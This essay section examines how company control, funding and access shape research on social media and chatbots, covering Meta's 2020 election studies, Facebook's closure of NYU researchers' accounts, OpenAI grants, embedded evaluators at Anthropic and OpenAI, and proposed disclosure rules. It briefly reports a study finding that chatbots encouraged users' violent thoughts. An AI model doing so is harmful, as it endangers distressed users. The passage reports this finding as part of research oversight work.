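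Meta was less cautious. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), it stressed that the academics had full independence and were not on its payroll. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to growing research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The academics disagreed with Meta's interpretation, as Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* recounts, and *Science* also objected. Wagner points out that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause of polarization. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but Stroud and Tucker persuaded it to wait.

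### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others. He called it "independence by permission". The academics were free within limits Meta set, and they could not always tell where those limits were.

Some of the academics wanted to test whether new features they designed would reduce polarization. Meta let them switch off existing features or reorder the feed, but not design anything its engineers would have to build. The studies could therefore show what happened without the algorithm, but not whether a better one was possible.

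The academics were also limited by what they knew to ask for. For one paper, the lead researchers wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data. When an academic protested, the Meta researcher said that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

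The order of the papers also helped Meta. Wagner says in *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and pushed to finish those first. The order also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyze than studies that combine several sources of data, and the academics agreed to it. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook had not harmed democracy, and the public had to wait for the rest of the results. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists a fifth paper in May 2024 and a sixth that December, a month after the next presidential election.

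Refusing Meta's money also meant that the academics needed their own funds for research assistants and a publicity team, which researchers at poorer universities could not have afforded. A rule that academics may take part only if the company doesn't pay them protects a study from one kind of influence, but it also limits the study to people from rich institutions.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

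Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm. In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the usual algorithm had changed. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues did not report in their paper.

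Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using the dataset of web links that Facebook had released through Social Science One. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the share was lower for more than half of it.

This matters because Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain about nine percentage points of that gap. This assumes that the 24% fall applied to the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, that people saw the same amount of content each day, and that the chronological feed was unaffected. Without the fall, the algorithmic feed would still have had about 32% less untrustworthy content.

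The real figure could be higher or lower. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and most of the 63 changes have no public date. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that election misinformation may have surged in those weeks, in which case 24% understates the effect of the changes.

Guess and colleagues stood by their study in a published reply. They had a fair defense, because their paper had warned that the results might have differed with another ranking system. The criticism also weakens their finding on polarization less, because they measured polarization directly through surveys. But readers could not have known from a general warning about algorithms that this one changed halfway through the experiment. Someone who read only the paper could have concluded that Facebook's ordinary feed was better at limiting misinformation than it was.

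Preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because it binds the researchers but leaves the company free to change the product. A company that knew it was under study could improve its product during the study, though Bagchi and colleagues do not claim that Meta did. Munger is more pessimistic, arguing in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments, so regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects.

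Chatbot companies also change their products often, and a new model or a revised safeguard can alter every reply overnight. The invented team should ask the company for a dated list of changes that covers the whole study. It should also send the chatbot the same few hundred invented messages every day, through ordinary accounts, and save the replies. Sudden shifts in the replies would reveal many of the changes missing from the company's list.

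### When the company closes the researchers' accounts

Researchers who use donated data don't have to ask the company's permission, but the company may still be able to interfere. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had chosen those ads. Outsiders could use this data to check Facebook's public archive of political ads, which was missing some ads.

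In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers shut the project down, and they refused. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts. The extension belonged to the volunteers and could keep running, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's ad archive tools and to CrowdTangle, which they were using for other work on misinformation.

Facebook said that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to it. It also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The concern about other people was legitimate to raise, since donated data often includes them. But here they were largely advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had also reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts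 or information about friends. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not forbid exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

A chatbot company could do the same to a team that collects conversations through a browser extension or tests the chatbot with invented users. The hypothetical team is safer with the official export, because donors use a feature the company provides. Its daily test messages are riskier, since many companies' terms restrict automated use and attempts to get around safeguards.

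The best-known proposal for protecting such work is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Shayne Longpre and colleagues published it in 2024, and more than 350 people supported it in an open letter. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and report problems responsibly. It also asks them to promise not to close these researchers' accounts for that work, with an independent body deciding who qualifies so that companies don't choose their own critics. The second promise would have mattered more to Edelson and McCoy, because Facebook closed their accounts but never sued them.

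US law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a study of how a chatbot answers suicidal people may not count as security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI bias and trustworthiness from the copyright law against bypassing digital locks. Voluntary promises from companies are quicker to obtain, but a company can withdraw them when a study becomes embarrassing, so a law would protect researchers better.

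### Who pays for the research

In December 2025 OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for grants totaling up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications. A panel of the company's own researchers and experts chose the winners. OpenAI asked for datasets, tests or practical insights that could inform its safety work and the wider field. One of its examples was research on slang that its classifiers might miss.

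This is useful work, and few public funders move as fast. But if the average grant were $50,000, OpenAI would fund at most 40 projects and turn down at least 96% of the applicants. A company with that much choice can shape a field without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half to study how the chatbot's design affects distressed users and half to study which users are most vulnerable. If the company funds 10 of the first group and 30 of the second, every paper may be honest, but it will have funded three times as many studies of users' vulnerabilities as of the chatbot's design.

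*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of funding "industrial distraction" and gives examples from other industries. Coca-Cola funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Both causes are real, but the research drew attention away from the sponsors' products. In a related strategy, "industrial selection", a company funds only scientists whose views and practices already suit it, then lets them work as they like.

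Sponsored research also tends to favor the sponsor. Drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer report greater effectiveness on average. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among those whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. These comparisons don't show how much of the difference arises because money influences researchers and how much because companies fund people who already agree with them. Either would tilt the published evidence in the sponsor's favor.

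Social media research has close ties to industry too. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

| What they looked for | Share |
|---|---|
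| Papers with a tie that the journal's rules covered | 49% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any industry tie | 20% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that nevertheless had a tie | 42% |
| Papers with an academic editor who had a recent tie | 35% |

None of the published papers disclosed the editors' ties. The count is broad, because a paper about X qualifies if one author once wrote an article with a Google employee, which may have had no influence. The count probably also misses a lot of company funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

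Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the worry that company money leads researchers to study users, though scientists who study sharing may just need company data more.

#### Does open research remove the problem?

The study of delusional spirals is good evidence that a company's money need not soften a paper. Moore and colleagues acknowledged a gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models, alongside support from the National Science Foundation and several fellowships. They still reported that chatbots had encouraged violent thoughts, and they called on companies to publish safety experiments whatever the outcome. They also released their definitions, annotation tool and analysis code, so a skeptic can apply the same definitions to other conversations and check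 whether they treated their sponsors leniently.

Openness helps even when the sponsor controls the data. In the Meta project's deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook before the election were somewhat less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction was sound practice, but Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues complain that Meta's earlier research used looser standards when claiming benefits for its products. Critics could make this comparison because the paper published both p-values.

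However, open methods reveal only how researchers did the studies they published, not which applicants the company rejected, which questions researchers avoided because they hoped for another grant, or which results stayed inside the company. One critical paper by people with several other sources of income is little evidence that someone whose job depends on a single sponsor is as free to criticize it. Free computing can create the same dependence as cash if a team could not afford to classify a million messages without it.

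The case against company money is therefore stronger for the field than for any one paper. A team that publishes its methods and could finish the study without the money can reasonably accept an unconditional gift. A company that wants to support independent research should pay into a common fund and let outsiders choose the projects. The hypothetical team, which intends to judge one company's chatbot, should take nothing from that company or its direct competitors and pay for the models it uses.

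### What OpenAI did with its joint study

A company that publishes a result is not obliged to act on it. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released joint research on emotional well-being, which found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times later investigated what happened inside the company.

OpenAI's safety researchers said the study had suggested a simple change, a message encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

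The doubts had some basis, since the trial could not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. But OpenAI had helped design the study, and a reminder to take a break is an easy precaution. The account relies largely on employees' recollections, so it doesn't establish why the idea stalled. Still, it suggests that a joint study should include a date by which the company will publicly explain what it plans to do about the findings and why.

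### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators mainly study how the companies train and control their models, rather than users' conversations. But the arrangements show how much a company will let outsiders publish after they have seen its confidential material, and a university team could ask for similar terms.

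Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-level access for a team from METR. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI signed up four organizations a month later, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. The table compares three of the arrangements.

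| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Selected models, records and employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can cut | Narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
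| What the assessors can say about the cuts | Whether they think the cuts were justified | How the cuts affect their conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

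Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses its terms unusually openly. Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each person who takes part. Transluce will report which requests for access the company refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with power over the company will see the material withheld from the public.

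Critics told NPR that OpenAI's program fell well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. These limits could leave assessors like Meta's academics, who received truthful answers but did not always know what to ask.

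Anthropic's broader access has not made everything public either. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. It could cut any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. The work had started in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

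METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the reasoning, but they know how much they are taking on trust, which is better than if METR had cut material without saying so. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

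A company may also want time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people in distress, because users could protect themselves if they knew. The invented team should agree to such a delay only for details that would help someone misuse the chatbot, and only until a fixed date.

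### The six tests applied

The table applies the tests to five ways of studying chatbot conversations. It describes typical arrangements, and a good contract can improve some of the answers.

| Test | In-house study | Joint study | Aggregate access | User donation | Vetted access by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The company | Both sides, within the company's limits | Researchers whom the company has chosen | The researchers | The researchers, within the risks the law covers |
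| Who sees the raw data? | The company | Often only the company | The company | The researchers | The researchers, as far as the regulator allows |
| Who can delay or stop publication? | The company | The company, on agreed grounds | The company, on agreed grounds | Nobody at the company, unless a court agrees | Nobody at the company, though confidentiality rules apply |
| Who pays? | The company | Mostly the company | The company for computing, others for the researchers' time | The researchers' funders | The researchers' funders, whom they must name |
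| Who can repeat the analysis? | The company | The company, and outsiders if it archives the data | The company; outsiders can recheck the totals | Other researchers, if donors agree | Another team, after a new application |
| Who can end access? | The company | The company | The company | Donors, or the company by changing the export | The regulator or a court |

Donation does best on most of these tests, but its samples are the least representative, and independence does not correct that. An in-house study fails every test and may still be accurate, since the company has the most complete data, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. The sensible response is to combine methods with different weaknesses. If the company's totals and the team's donated histories both show that answers become more dangerous in long conversations, the result is less likely to be explained by the company's control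 over its data or by the skewed sample of donors.

### What a paper should disclose

The usual statement that "the authors declare no competing interests" is too short for this kind of research, and often wrong. Bagchi and colleagues did better in a few lines. They acknowledged a data agreement with Meta, named their funders, and stated that Meta had no part in the study and had not reviewed it. A paper on chatbot conversations should also cover:

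- How the question arose, and any question or data request that the company refused.
- Who handled the raw conversations, and what the authors could not see.
- Every known change to the chatbot during the study, with its date, and whether the company agreed to report such changes.
- What the company read before publication, how long it had, and what it asked the authors to alter or remove.
- Each author's grants, gifts, free computing, jobs and joint projects with AI companies over the past five years, with amounts. *Science* already looks back five years, while *Nature* asks for three.
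- The preregistered plan, and any departures from it.
- What another team would need in order to repeat the work, and who could refuse to supply it.
- Who could have ended the researchers' access, and whether anyone threatened to.

Editors and reviewers should tell the journal about the same ties to the company, and the journal should publish the editor's. The authors should attach the contract itself if they can.

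The invented team could disclose all this in one paragraph: "Company X supplied totals from 250,000 conversations, and we never saw the text. It refused one of our twelve questions, the one about users under 18. It changed its model on 14 March, halfway through the study period, and told us in May. It reviewed this paper for 21 days and requested four changes. We made three, which corrected our description of its software, and declined the fourth, which would have removed the word 'dangerous' from the title. We paid for all computing. In 2024, the second author received a $20,000 gift from Company Y, a competitor of Company X. Company X could have ended our access at any time."
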